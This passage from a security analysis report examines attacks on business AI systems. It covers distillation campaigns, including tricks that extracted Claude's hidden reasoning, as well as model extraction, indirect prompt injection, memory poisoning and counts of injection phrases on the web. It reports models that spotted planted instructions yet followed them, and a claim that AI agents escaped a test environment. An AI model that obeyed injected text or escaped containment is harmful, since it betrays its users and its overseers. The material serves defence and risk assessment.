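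| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Technical clues, and timing that matched its public product plans |

A single request in such a campaign can look harmless, as in Anthropic's example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Shared payment methods, synchronised timing and related internet addresses also linked the accounts. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so many might have passed for ordinary customers if Anthropic had checked them individually.

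Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The numbers had grown considerably by September, when Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), an earlier letter from Anthropic to US lawmakers had put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million, but only for 22 April to 5 June.

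Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers and collected the exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Some contained internal code and working passwords, so businesses that thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model were also sending their secrets to Anthropic.

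### How the accused companies and governments responded

None of the three companies accused in February had replied to a request for comment when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Moonshot did respond to similar suspicions about Kimi K3, which it released in July. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business sales, said K3's improvement came from an original design and not from distilling existing models (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*).

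The White House took the opposite view. Citing information held by the US government, its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, The Insider reports in *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence for this, Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

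The public evidence was ambiguous. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers. This suggests that K3's training data included text from Claude, but Moonshot could have collected that text from the public web. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3's release, accepted that distillation alone could not explain how well K3 performed.

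China's Ministry of Commerce said the US accusations had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard, because many US companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, notes that the ministry denied the practice while arguing that it was common in both countries.

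The US government has so far promised more action than it has taken. In April it promised to share information, help develop best practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign companies accountable, which Uren found underwhelming. In June it held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a formal warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and said that distillation was the core of the companies' AI strategy and that the Chinese government likely knew about it. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

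The agencies' dates for DeepSeek are slightly inconsistent. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Outsiders cannot check most of the attributions, because the evidence is in private logs. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and uses the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

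### Attack, breach of contract or competition?

Lichtenberg (2026) describes a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate technique, but objects to covert, unauthorised copying on an industrial scale, usually done using fake identities, stolen payment cards or stolen access keys.

These are separate wrongs. A developer that bought access under its own name and trained a competing model on the answers might still break the provider's terms of service. Using a stolen key harms the key's owner even if the thief never trains a model.

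It is unclear how US law applies to these campaigns. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, calls it an open question whether a model's collected answers count as trade secrets. Computer-fraud charges may fit better because the companies allegedly used fraudulent credentials to get around access restrictions, but prosecutors would struggle to enforce them against people in China. One policy expert has asked Congress to make it a crime to distil a model in breach of its terms of service, which suggests that the breach alone may not be a crime now.

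Critics also accuse the US companies of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. Elon Musk said Anthropic was guilty of stealing training data "at massive scale". Just Security replies that this does not excuse tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that copyright owners can sue US companies in US courts.

The Chinese ministry's charge of a double standard has some support. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the US company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. However, Moonshot publishes that model's weights, so Thinking Machines would not have needed fake accounts.

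If Anthropic's account is accurate, the campaigns were cognitive infrastructure attacks, because the companies used deception to copy a system without permission. Buying transcripts from a reseller, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, is harder to classify, because the buyer may not have deceived Anthropic even if the reseller did.

### Does an imitation inherit the original's abilities and safeguards?

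The three-query copy of the loan score behaves exactly like the original because it is the same formula. A distilled model learns only what the collected answers reveal, and its quality also depends on its developer's data, design and computing power.

Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Fox News that the Chinese companies' gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but that Anthropic could not measure them precisely. In September Anthropic said its own research had produced large improvements with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also said distillation could increase a model's dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the exchanges barely mentioned those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. Anthropic gave no figures for either finding.

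Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over to the imitation. This is plausible, since a provider's defences include separate filters and account checks that an imitation cannot learn from the original model's answers. A collection of coding exchanges would also contain few examples of Claude refusing a dangerous request. The developer of the imitation can add its own safeguards, but a business shouldn't assume that a model that writes like Claude will resist prompt injection as well as Claude does.

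### Limiting queries and answers

A rate limit, which caps the number of queries a customer can send, doesn't stop an attacker who needs only three queries. It helps more if the lender also hides its probabilities. At 20 queries a day, an attack that takes 2,050 queries would last 103 days, but an attacker with ten accounts could finish in 11 days.

Anthropic has the same problem on a larger scale. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic therefore tries to link suspicious accounts to a single organisation and act against them together. It can also require users to verify their identity, but Uren describes intermediaries who forge documents, or who travel to poorer countries and recruit real people to pass the checks. He doubts that the US government can do much to disrupt this market, because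 its customers also include students, programmers and hobbyists in China.

A language-model provider can also restrict its answers, as the lender does by hiding its probabilities. Claude gives users a summary of its reasoning, plus a reference that software can use to retrieve the full version in later requests. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to convert them back into the full reasoning. Changing the text that comes before Claude's reasoning is a common way to extract it, so Anthropic has since stopped new API accounts from doing this.

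Stronger defences on one model may just shift the copying to others. Anthropic says that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, gave up on distilling Fable's hacking skills and switched to an older Claude model and another US company's model, which it thought had weaker safeguards.

The three US agencies recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. But an honest customer that runs the same analysis on thousands of contracts might look like a distiller, and the provider could then give it deliberately worse answers without telling it.

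The agencies also recommend sharing information, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began doing in April through an industry group, according to The Insider. Tom's Hardware points out that none of these measures can easily stop a developer from buying conversations legitimate users have already had.

### Copying a company's own scoring or pricing model

A business can lose a commercial advantage if a competitor copies its model. Suppose the pump company's website calculates prices from four factors, such as order size and delivery distance, and each factor adds a fixed amount per unit. A competitor could work out the whole formula from five well-chosen quotes, then predict every other quote and undercut it by 1%, without the years of sales data behind the formula. Customers need exact prices, so the company can't hide them or round them much. It would also struggle to call this an attack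 unless the competitor used false identities, because asking for quotes is ordinary market research.

A copy of a screening model also lets an attacker privately test ways to evade the original. With the copied loan score, an applicant who earns $40,000 and owes $20,000 can work out that the lender would refuse him but would approve him if he hid $7,500 of the debt. He sends the lender only one application, so a limit on repeat applications doesn't stop him.

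An imperfect copy can still be useful to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which an imitation agreed with the original only about 80% of the time, yet inputs designed to fool the imitation were still likely to fool the original. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) adds that companies may retune their models daily, which gives attackers another reason not to aim for an exact copy. If the lender adjusts its weights only slightly, the applicant can hide $9,000 instead of $7,500 to allow for the change.

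Copying a model can also expose the people in its training data. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy a model trained to recognise 40 people, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy. Without the copy, this would have taken about 800,000 queries. A loan-scoring model with three parameters would reveal far less about any individual borrower.

The lender can make copying harder by scoring only complete applications from people whose identity it has checked. It can also look for implausible queries, such as an applicant with no income and no debt, or a series of applications that differ in only one number. These measures don't help if an intruder steals the stored weights. But a copy is much less useful for fraud if the lender gets each applicant's debts from a credit bureau, because the applicant can't leave out $7,500 of debt.

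## How these attacks compare with established cyber threats

The break-in at McKinsey looks very much like a conventional hack, but copying a model through its answers looks quite different. The table compares all seven cases.

| Case | Part attacked | Property harmed | Attacker | Harm shown | Would an ordinary control have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's Lilli | Standing instructions in a database | Confidentiality, with integrity at risk | A security start-up's AI agent | Access to a live system, but no altered advice | Yes: a login on every endpoint and a fixed list of field names |
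| EchoLeak | Retrieved email | Confidentiality | Security researchers | A working demonstration, with no known victim | Partly: removing all outside links and images would have closed this way out |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | Memory | Integrity | 31 companies promoting themselves | Real attempts, with no measured effect on purchases | Partly: the assistant could have asked before saving |
| Chinese tax fraud | Input to a face check | Integrity | Criminals | False invoices worth 500 million yuan | Probably: an identity check in person |
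| 250 poisoned documents | Training data | Integrity | Researchers | A hidden fault in laboratory models | Unclear: filters may catch gibberish but miss plausible text |
| Servers and suppliers | Gateways, packages and providers | Confidentiality and availability | Criminals and unidentified intruders | Over 3,400 infected servers, and stolen keys and prompts | Often: prompt updates, separate keys and spending limits |
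| Distillation campaigns | The model itself | Confidentiality | Rival developers, according to Anthropic | Over 16 million exchanges collected, with an unmeasured gain to the rivals | Partly: identity checks and usage limits raise the cost |

In most of these cases, the attacker used an input the AI system routinely accepts, such as an email, link, video or question. At McKinsey and in the attacks on servers, intruders mainly exploited flaws in the software around the model.

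The cases differ more in their demonstrated harm. The tax fraud and the attacks on servers had clear victims, and so did the distillation campaigns if Anthropic's account is accurate. But the server attackers mostly took computing power, passwords and keys, which criminals also steal from companies that use no AI. The tax fraud is the only one of the seven cases in which the attacker demonstrably made money from a wrong decision by the AI itself.

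### Entry, detection, repair and recovery

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* draws on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between October 2024 and November 2025. Among breaches not caused by employees' errors or misuse, attackers got in through a software flaw in 31%, through phishing in 16% and with stolen login details in 13%. Ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files or threaten to publish them, was involved in 48% of all breaches.

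| Threat | Entry | How the victim usually finds out | Repair | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | A software flaw, a stolen password or phishing | A ransom demand | Close the way in and replace passwords | Restore backups, though the thieves keep any stolen data |
| Phishing and payment fraud | A message that an employee believes | Missing money or a strange login | Reset accounts and confirm payments by phone | Ask the bank to reverse the transfer |
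| Software exploit | A flaw in code | An alert, an outage or a warning from outside | Install the corrected version | Rebuild the affected machines |
| Insider fraud | Access that comes with the job | An audit or a colleague's tip | Remove the access and divide the duties | Correct the records and pursue the money |
| Corrupted AI judgement | Text, images or data that the system reads by design | Someone happens to question an answer | Remove the planted material and limit what the model can do | Find and redo the decisions that relied on it |

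Indirect prompt injection is most like phishing in how the attacker gets in. In both, an outsider sends a plausible message to a person or system that has more access than the sender. A phishing email has to fool an employee, but EchoLeak worked without the employee opening anything.

For detection and recovery, insider fraud is a better comparison. A purchasing manager who takes bribes uses his own login, breaks no technical rule and can give a sensible reason for each choice. An assistant with a planted preference for one valve maker is much the same. In both cases, the company has to go back through old decisions to find the bad ones. Investigators can check the manager's bank account for bribes, but an assistant has no bank account to check. An edited system prompt also reaches every buyer in the company, while one corrupt manager could hardly influence them all.

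Verizon classes only 3% of breaches as privilege misuse, the category closest to insider fraud. That figure is probably a poor measure of how common bribery is, because Verizon counts an event as a breach only if an unauthorised party obtains data. Under that definition, a skewed supplier ranking would not count as a breach, whether a manager or an AI system produced it.

### Why a corrupted judgement raises no alarm

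Ransomware gangs reveal themselves to demand payment, whereas an attacker who has planted a preference in a company's AI assistant benefits most if the company never finds out.

Security tools are little help when planted text changes a model's recommendation, because the model is still reading text and writing an answer as usual. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* gives the example of a financial system that an attacker feeds biased information over many interactions. The system's conclusions gradually shift, but it still operates normally by every technical measure.

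Monitoring the assistant's answers instead would be a slow way to detect an attack, because answers also vary for legitimate reasons. Suppose a valve maker normally wins 20% of the pump company's valve tenders, and a planted note raises that to 40%. In ten tenders it would win four on average, instead of two. But an uncompromised assistant would also give it four or more wins about 12% of the time, so a buyer would have little reason to suspect anything. Twenty wins in 50 tenders would be very suspicious, because chance alone would produce at least that many less than once in 1,000 times, but by then the company would have placed about ten orders with the wrong supplier.

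This assumes that someone is counting how often the supplier succeeds and that the company knows the supplier's normal success rate. The company may not know that rate if it introduced the assistant at about the time of the attack.

### Why a model weakness is hard to patch

After a programmer fixes a flaw in code, the same attack usually stops working altogether. Once McKinsey had closed Lilli's exposed endpoints, an attacker who sent the same requests again would have failed.

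A language model has no single line of code that a developer could correct to stop these attacks. The same weights let it follow its owner's instructions and instructions in a supplier's bid, so a developer cannot simply delete one ability and keep the other. More training can make an attack succeed less often, but the attacker can then look for wording that the training did not cover. Gavish (2026) says in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection is not a problem a company can solve and then forget.

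Ordinary software often stays vulnerable too, because somebody has to install the fix. Verizon studied flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Hosted AI systems have an advantage because the provider can install a fix for every customer at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

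How hard the damage is to repair also depends on what the attacker changed. A company can fix an edited system prompt or a planted memory within minutes of finding it, but the developer may have to retrain the model or go back to an older one to remove a backdoor. If a rival has copied the model through distillation, the rival keeps the copy and there is nothing to repair.

### Reconstructing an attack when outputs vary

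An investigator can usually rerun an ordinary program with the same input and get the same result. A language model typically chooses each token partly at random from the likely ones, so its answer can differ between runs. The provider may also have updated the model since the attack, and the assistant's memory and documents may have changed.

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied what evidence an agent leaves behind. They installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on a virtual computer. They saved a copy of the disk after each action, then compared successive copies to see which files had changed.

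The most detailed record was the session transcript, which contained the conversation, traces of the model's reasoning and the tools it had used. Other files held the agent's memory, its scheduled tasks and earlier versions of its settings. OpenClaw kept its running logs in a temporary folder, so they may be gone by the time an investigator looks for them.

Gruber and Hilgert warn that identical inputs can leave different traces, because the model helps determine which tools the agent uses. A missing trace is therefore weak evidence that no attack happened. Investigators should also be careful about rerunning the agent on the original computer, since the new run could change the agent's memory and transcripts.

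An investigator who has the exact text the model received can test a suspicious line statistically. Suppose she runs the valve tender 100 times with a hidden line from a supplier's bid and 100 times without it, using the same model version and settings. The supplier comes first in 70 runs with the line and 20 without it. The line influences the model, but she can't be sure that it decided the original tender. If the line never counts against the supplier, about 20 of the 70 wins would have happened without it, so the chance that it decided the original tender is about 50 in 70, or 71%.

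Text planted in evidence can also mislead a language model that investigators use to read it. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) describes how ordinary text planted on a copy of a disk led a model to relabel photographs it could not access. In another demonstration, a model detected the planted note, evaluated it and still followed it. These were proofs of concept on locally run models. Giving the model access to the images stopped the relabelling on only one of the two models tried, so investigators should treat such a model's findings as leads to check.

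Once investigators understand an attack, they usually warn other companies by sharing indicators of compromise, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of the attacker's server. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews how this could work for AI. Exact matching is less useful for prompts, since an attacker can easily reword them. The paper therefore discusses ways to measure how closely a new prompt, model or other file resembles a known malicious one.

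### How common injections are on the web

The best counts of prompt injections come from web pages, which researchers can search without access to any company's systems. In April 2026 Google reported on a search of the web archive Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Its researchers looked for phrases typical of prompt injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the initial matches were harmless, including research papers and blog posts about prompt injection, so the researchers used the Gemini model to judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, then checked the results by hand.

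Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and instructions for AI agents to stay away. A small number of pages tried to steal data or delete files. Most of these attempts were crude, and Google saw few of the advanced techniques that security researchers had already published. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Google did not say how many malicious pages it found, so the increase could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Some of the increase could also reflect differences in which pages the archive captured each month.

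Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) count prompt injections found online in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases associated with prompt injection. They found more examples to check using Censys and Shodan, two search engines for devices and servers connected to the internet. Reviewers grouped similar matches, inspected them and removed tutorials and news articles.

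| Source | Matches | Confirmed injections | Websites or servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27,860 | 12,075 | 285 |
| Censys | 2,805 | 2,771 | 1,700 |
| Shodan | 541 | 541 | 155 |

Only 12,075 of the 15,387 injections came from the 1.2 billion addresses, though the two totals are often paired. They were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. That rate is hard to reconcile with Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which describes the open web as slowly filling up with traps for AI agents. Most of the injections were not new, either. Of the affected pages that researchers could find in an archive from a year earlier, 66% already contained one.

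About 4,100 of the injections were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work, and about 3,100 were meant to reveal whether a visitor was a bot, so many were not attacks on a business's AI. The largest group, nearly 8,900, was meant to disrupt the model, for instance by telling it to print the word "cabbage" five million times. About 1,500 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, website or job candidate, and 13 were meant to steal data. Some injections belonged to more than one group.

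Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections and that nearly all tried to replace the model's task outright. This is partly because they searched for specific phrases, which would have missed subtle wording like that in the EchoLeak email. They describe their count as a lower bound.

They then tested whether models followed the injected instructions, choosing 100 different injections at random and asking 13 models to summarise the pages, each in four formats. Of the 5,200 attempts, 81 (1.6%) succeeded. Small models given plain text followed the injections most often, in 8% of attempts, while the two closed models, including GPT-5.4, did so in 0.6% of attempts across all formats.

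Plain text was riskier because it removed the formatting that showed the model which passages the website had hidden. The full web code looked safer partly because some pages were too long for the models, which returned errors in 20% of attempts. In six cases, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

Based on the two rates together, an agent that summarised random web pages would follow an injection about once every 8 million pages. This is a rough estimate, and it is little help in judging the risk from a determined attacker, who would put the text in a bid or email that the target is likely to read. Most of the injections were also crude, and the memory experiments showed that optimised wording can be much more effective.

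### What breach surveys and insurance claims show

Surveys by security vendors tend to make attacks on AI look more common than records of losses do. IBM (2026) reported that more than 20% of organisations had a breach targeting AI models or applications. However, all 602 organisations that the Ponemon Institute surveyed for IBM had suffered some kind of breach between March 2025 and February 2026, so the figure does not apply to businesses in general. IBM also sells security products, and its announcement does not define an attack that targets AI.

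The causes it lists are mostly familiar. Compromised applications, plug-ins and programming interfaces accounted for 27% of these breaches, and badly configured cloud services for another 27%.

IBM's cost figures are harder to interpret because IBM gives $6 million as the average cost of two different kinds of attack. In its announcement, the figure is for breaches in which attackers used AI, mostly for deepfakes and malware, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. On the web page for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), it is for model inversion attacks, in which someone reconstructs training data from a model's answers. The two averages may happen to be equal, or one description may be wrong.

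By contrast, the insurer Resilience found no losses from prompt injection, model exploitation or misuse of AI agents in its clients' claims for the first half of 2026 (*2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report*, 2026). Attackers began 85.3% of losses by deceiving a person, up from 17.7% two years earlier. Resilience also sorts the losses by what the attackers did next, and extortion, mainly ransomware, caused 73% of them.

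In one of Resilience's cases, a chief financial officer joined an audio call on which AI-generated voices imitated the company's chief executive and a lawyer. The fake chief executive asked for a transfer to pay for an acquisition. Resilience recovered all the money through the banks. The attackers used AI to deceive a person, and a phone call to the real chief executive would have stopped the attack.

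Other insurers also report mostly familiar crimes. According to Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), 58% of claims involved fraudulent transfers or business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate a work email account. Chubb says AI multiplies existing risks and does not create entirely new categories of claims.

Zero losses from one type of attack in six months is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Resilience saw few losses of any kind. It received 45.9 claims per 100 policies, and only 3.4% of those claims had led to a loss, or about 1.6 losses per 100 policies. If it had 1,000 policies, that would be about 16 losses, and a type of attack that normally caused 2% of losses would have had a 72% chance of causing none of them.

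Insurers also learn only about harm that their clients notice. A pump company that bought worse valves because of a planted memory would probably blame the valve maker or no one. Resilience's figures are therefore good evidence that attacks on AI are not yet causing many large, obvious losses, but they provide little evidence about losses that clients don't notice.

### A new kind of threat or a new target?

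Some researchers think defending against these attacks requires new security properties. The CIA+TA proposal, by the independent researcher Yuksel Aydin, adds trust and autonomy to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Trust means checking whether a system's claims are well founded, and autonomy means preserving people's ability to make their own decisions when an AI advises them.

The "Summarize with AI" buttons fit this proposal well. When the user clicks a button, the assistant accurately stores the text it receives, and nobody breaks into anything. Integrity is therefore intact if it covers only unauthorised changes to data, which is a narrow reading. But trust fails because the assistant now calls a company trustworthy on the company's own word, and autonomy fails because the assistant steers the user's later choices without the user's knowledge.

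Aydin tested seven kinds of weakness in 12,180 trials on seven models. Prompts that told models to verify information had no measurable effect on some models' tendency to accept false claims from their context, and increased errors in others by up to 135%. It is unusual for a defence to backfire when used on a different model, and this supports testing each AI system separately.

The proposal's risk scores are less convincing. Aydin multiplied each attack's success rate by its impact and by a measure of how much models differ, then rescaled the result:

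score = 10 × (result − lowest result) / (highest result − lowest result)

The formula always gives a score of 0 to the weakness with the lowest result of the seven. Getting a model to adopt a false identity worked in 22% of trials in the median model, but it scores 0 because the other six results were higher. Aydin also gave every weakness the same impact, so the scores do not distinguish a serious mistake from a trivial one. Some of the weaknesses, such as inventing citations, do not require an attacker.

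The opposing view is that most of these attacks exploit ordinary security failures, now in AI systems. Lilli had an SQL injection flaw and endpoints that required no login. The attackers who tampered with LiteLLM used stolen credentials, and many owners of infected servers had not installed updates. Even the distillation campaigns relied on fake accounts. Foundjem and colleagues found a similar pattern in machine learning software, where the most frequent flaws included poor input checking and memory errors, both of which are decades old.

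MITRE ATLAS, the public catalogue that includes the Chinese tax fraud, supports parts of both views. It is modelled on MITRE ATT&CK, an older catalogue of conventional attacks. Both divide an attack into stages according to the attacker's goal, such as researching the victim or gaining access, and list the techniques used at each stage. Foundjem and colleagues explain that the early stages are much the same for AI, but ATLAS adds techniques with no close equivalent in ordinary software, such as poisoning training data. Aydin maps all seven weaknesses to ATLAS, but some matches are loose. Invented citations, for example, come under "societal harm".

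ATLAS includes tests by security companies as well as crimes, so its size doesn't show how often attacks happen. Foundjem and colleagues drew only 26 real-world incidents from it. The AI Incident Database is larger, with 1,366 incidents by March 2026 according to Krawczyk and colleagues, but it also covers accidents, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian.

A fault in one popular AI model could affect thousands of companies at once, because many depend on the same few providers. Businesses already face this kind of risk with other shared suppliers. Resilience attributed 81.5% of losses to incidents at vendors in the first half of 2024 but only 2.3% two years later. The share varies this much because a single incident at a widely used supplier can account for most of the losses in a period. A hidden fault in a shared model could cause a similar spike in losses, although the companies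 affected might take much longer to notice it.

The familiar view explains most of the documented losses, but not EchoLeak, the planted memories or poisoned training data. In those cases the attacker could succeed even if every login and permission worked as intended, because the model acted on the attacker's text. The method is new, but the resulting harm can still be described as a loss of confidentiality or integrity. EchoLeak exposed confidential data, and a skewed ranking is a loss of integrity if integrity covers a system's decisions as well as its stored data.

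The tax fraud does not require a new property either, because the criminals' videos lacked authenticity, which is already an established security property. Distillation fits the old properties least well, because the provider willingly gives each answer and only the full collection reveals something valuable. Confidentiality is an awkward fit for distillation, but still a closer one than trust or autonomy, which do not cover it at all.

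## Should businesses treat their models as critical assets?

A critical asset is something whose loss or corruption would seriously harm an organisation. The organisation therefore lists it on a register, gives it an owner, monitors it and prepares to recover it. Many AI decision systems fit that description, but the model is often the easiest part to replace. The pump company rents its model and could switch to another provider's, but no provider could replace its ranking rules or supplier files. Any new model would also have the assistant's access to the purchasing system.

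It therefore makes more sense to list the whole system on the register than the model alone, and only if the system's decisions matter. An assistant that ranks suppliers probably belongs there, but one that summarises meetings usually does not.

### What the label commits a company to

Labelling a model a critical asset commits a company to an inventory, a named owner, an impact assessment, access control, integrity checks, monitoring, a tested fallback and an incident plan. For the procurement assistant, the inventory would list the model and its version, the system prompt, each document collection it searches, the memory store, and every account and access key at the provider or gateway. If the company ran its own model, the inventory would also include the weights file.

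Inventories miss some AI systems because suppliers keep adding AI to products that companies already own. AI added this way can be hard to identify, according to *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The pump company might find that its accounting software has for months been using a model to approve invoices.

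Each item needs an owner with the authority to stop its use. The head of purchasing is the natural owner of the system prompt and the supplier files, because she can tell a sensible ranking rule from an odd one. The IT department would own the provider accounts and any weights. Memory is harder to assign because the assistant keeps separate notes for each buyer. Buyers can review their own notes, but one person should own the settings for what the assistant may save.

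The impact assessment covers what would happen if someone stole, altered or disabled each item. An altered system prompt could skew every ranking, while a false supplier file would mostly affect one supplier and a planted memory would mostly affect one buyer. Losing the provider account would stop the assistant completely. Stolen weights would matter little if the company had downloaded a public model, but a lot if it had trained the model on confidential bids.

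The next four tasks differ more from part to part.

| Part | Who may change it | Integrity check | What to monitor | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Two engineers acting together | Compare the file's fingerprint with the developer's | Large transfers from the server | A clean offline copy, or a rented model |
| System prompt | The head of purchasing, with a second approval | Compare the live text with a signed copy | Edits outside the usual release process | The last approved version |
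| Retrieval data | Staff, with suppliers' files in a separate folder | Record each file's source and date | Hidden text, and files that suddenly appear in many answers | A dated backup |
| Memory | The assistant, once the user confirms | Record where each note came from | The same supplier in several buyers' notes | Work with memory switched off |
| Provider accounts | Two named administrators | Compare users, keys and permissions with the inventory | Spending, new users and unfamiliar addresses | A second provider, with a contract and keys ready |

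A fallback is reliable only if somebody has tried it. A prompt that works well with one model may produce different rankings with another, so the company should run a few dozen old tenders through the second provider's model and compare the results. Buyers should also rank suppliers by hand occasionally, because they will get slower if they never practise.

The incident plan names the person who can switch the assistant off and sets the order of work. Staff should copy the prompt, memory and logs before they restore anything, since restoring can overwrite the evidence. The next steps depend on which part was attacked. After a prompt change or a false file, the company restores the approved version and rechecks the affected orders. A planted memory may have copies, so staff have to search for those too. If an account leaks, staff replace its keys and check for users the intruder added. Nobody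 can take back stolen weights, so the plan for that case mostly covers whom to tell.

### Dependence, silent errors and shared providers

The case for treating a model as a critical asset starts with how much the business depends on it. An assistant that ranks suppliers is a convenience if buyers can still do the ranking by hand at a tolerable pace, but it is much more than a convenience if the company has shrunk its purchasing team because of it. A company can find out which applies by switching the assistant off for a day, but not from surveys of AI use.

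A corrupted AI system also does harm while it appears to work, so the losses continue until someone questions its answers. Its similarity to insider fraud suggests that this could take months, but too few cases are known to give a typical figure. Slow detection is therefore the least certain step in the argument.

Finally, many companies depend on the same few providers. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a flaw in one foundation model can spread to everything that other firms have built on it. Many companies also depend on the same sites to get their models. According to SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, AI agents escaped from a sealed test environment at OpenAI and broke into one such site, Hugging Face.

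European finance has some of the best figures on supplier failures. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* reports that EU financial firms recorded 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025. About 29% (roughly 980) originated with outside providers, while only about 10% were cybersecurity incidents. Two-thirds of all incidents caused little or no disruption. Supplier failures are therefore common and often mild, at least in a sector that prepares for them. The figures include only incidents that somebody noticed, so we can learn little from them about silent corruption.

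Sharing a provider also has advantages, because a large one can afford better security than the pump company can. The pump company can't change how few providers there are, but it can choose its fallback carefully. A second provider that runs the same model would help in an outage but would have any hidden fault in that model.

### What silent corruption costs compared with an outage

A company can make a rough estimate of the harm from corrupted decisions:

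loss = decisions per day × share corrupted × cost per error × days undetected

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the pump company's assistant ranks suppliers for 40 purchases each working day. An attacker's planted text changes the top-ranked supplier for 5% of these purchases, each wrong choice costs an average of $500 in higher prices and poorer parts, and nobody notices for 90 working days.

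loss = 40 × 0.05 × $500 × 90 = $90,000

The cost of an outage is easier to estimate. If the assistant is unavailable for a day and each of that day's 40 purchases costs an extra $150 in staff time and delay, the company loses $6,000. The silent attack costs 15 times as much, even though it affects only two purchases a day.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

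| Assumption | Low value and loss | High value and loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per day | 30: $67,500 | 50: $112,500 |
| Share corrupted | 1%: $18,000 | 10%: $180,000 |
| Cost per error | $200: $36,000 | $1,000: $180,000 |
| Working days undetected | 2: $2,000 | 250: $250,000 |

Detection time is the only assumption that can make the attack cost the company less than the outage within these ranges. The two cost the same if the company finds the attack after six working days. The ranges are also guesses, but the one for detection time should be the widest. The company knows how many purchases it makes, but an attack could go undetected for a day or several years.

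A different kind of business could get the opposite answer. If an outage also stopped a production line and cost $150,000 a day, an attack would have to go unnoticed for 150 working days, or about seven months, to do as much damage. That company should spend first on a fallback.

The average cost per error can also understate the loss if one error is far more expensive than the rest. The attack in the example corrupts 180 purchases. If 179 of them cost a few hundred dollars each and the other is a faulty valve that floods a customer's factory, the total could reach millions of dollars. Businesses therefore need to estimate the cost of errors in safety-critical parts separately.

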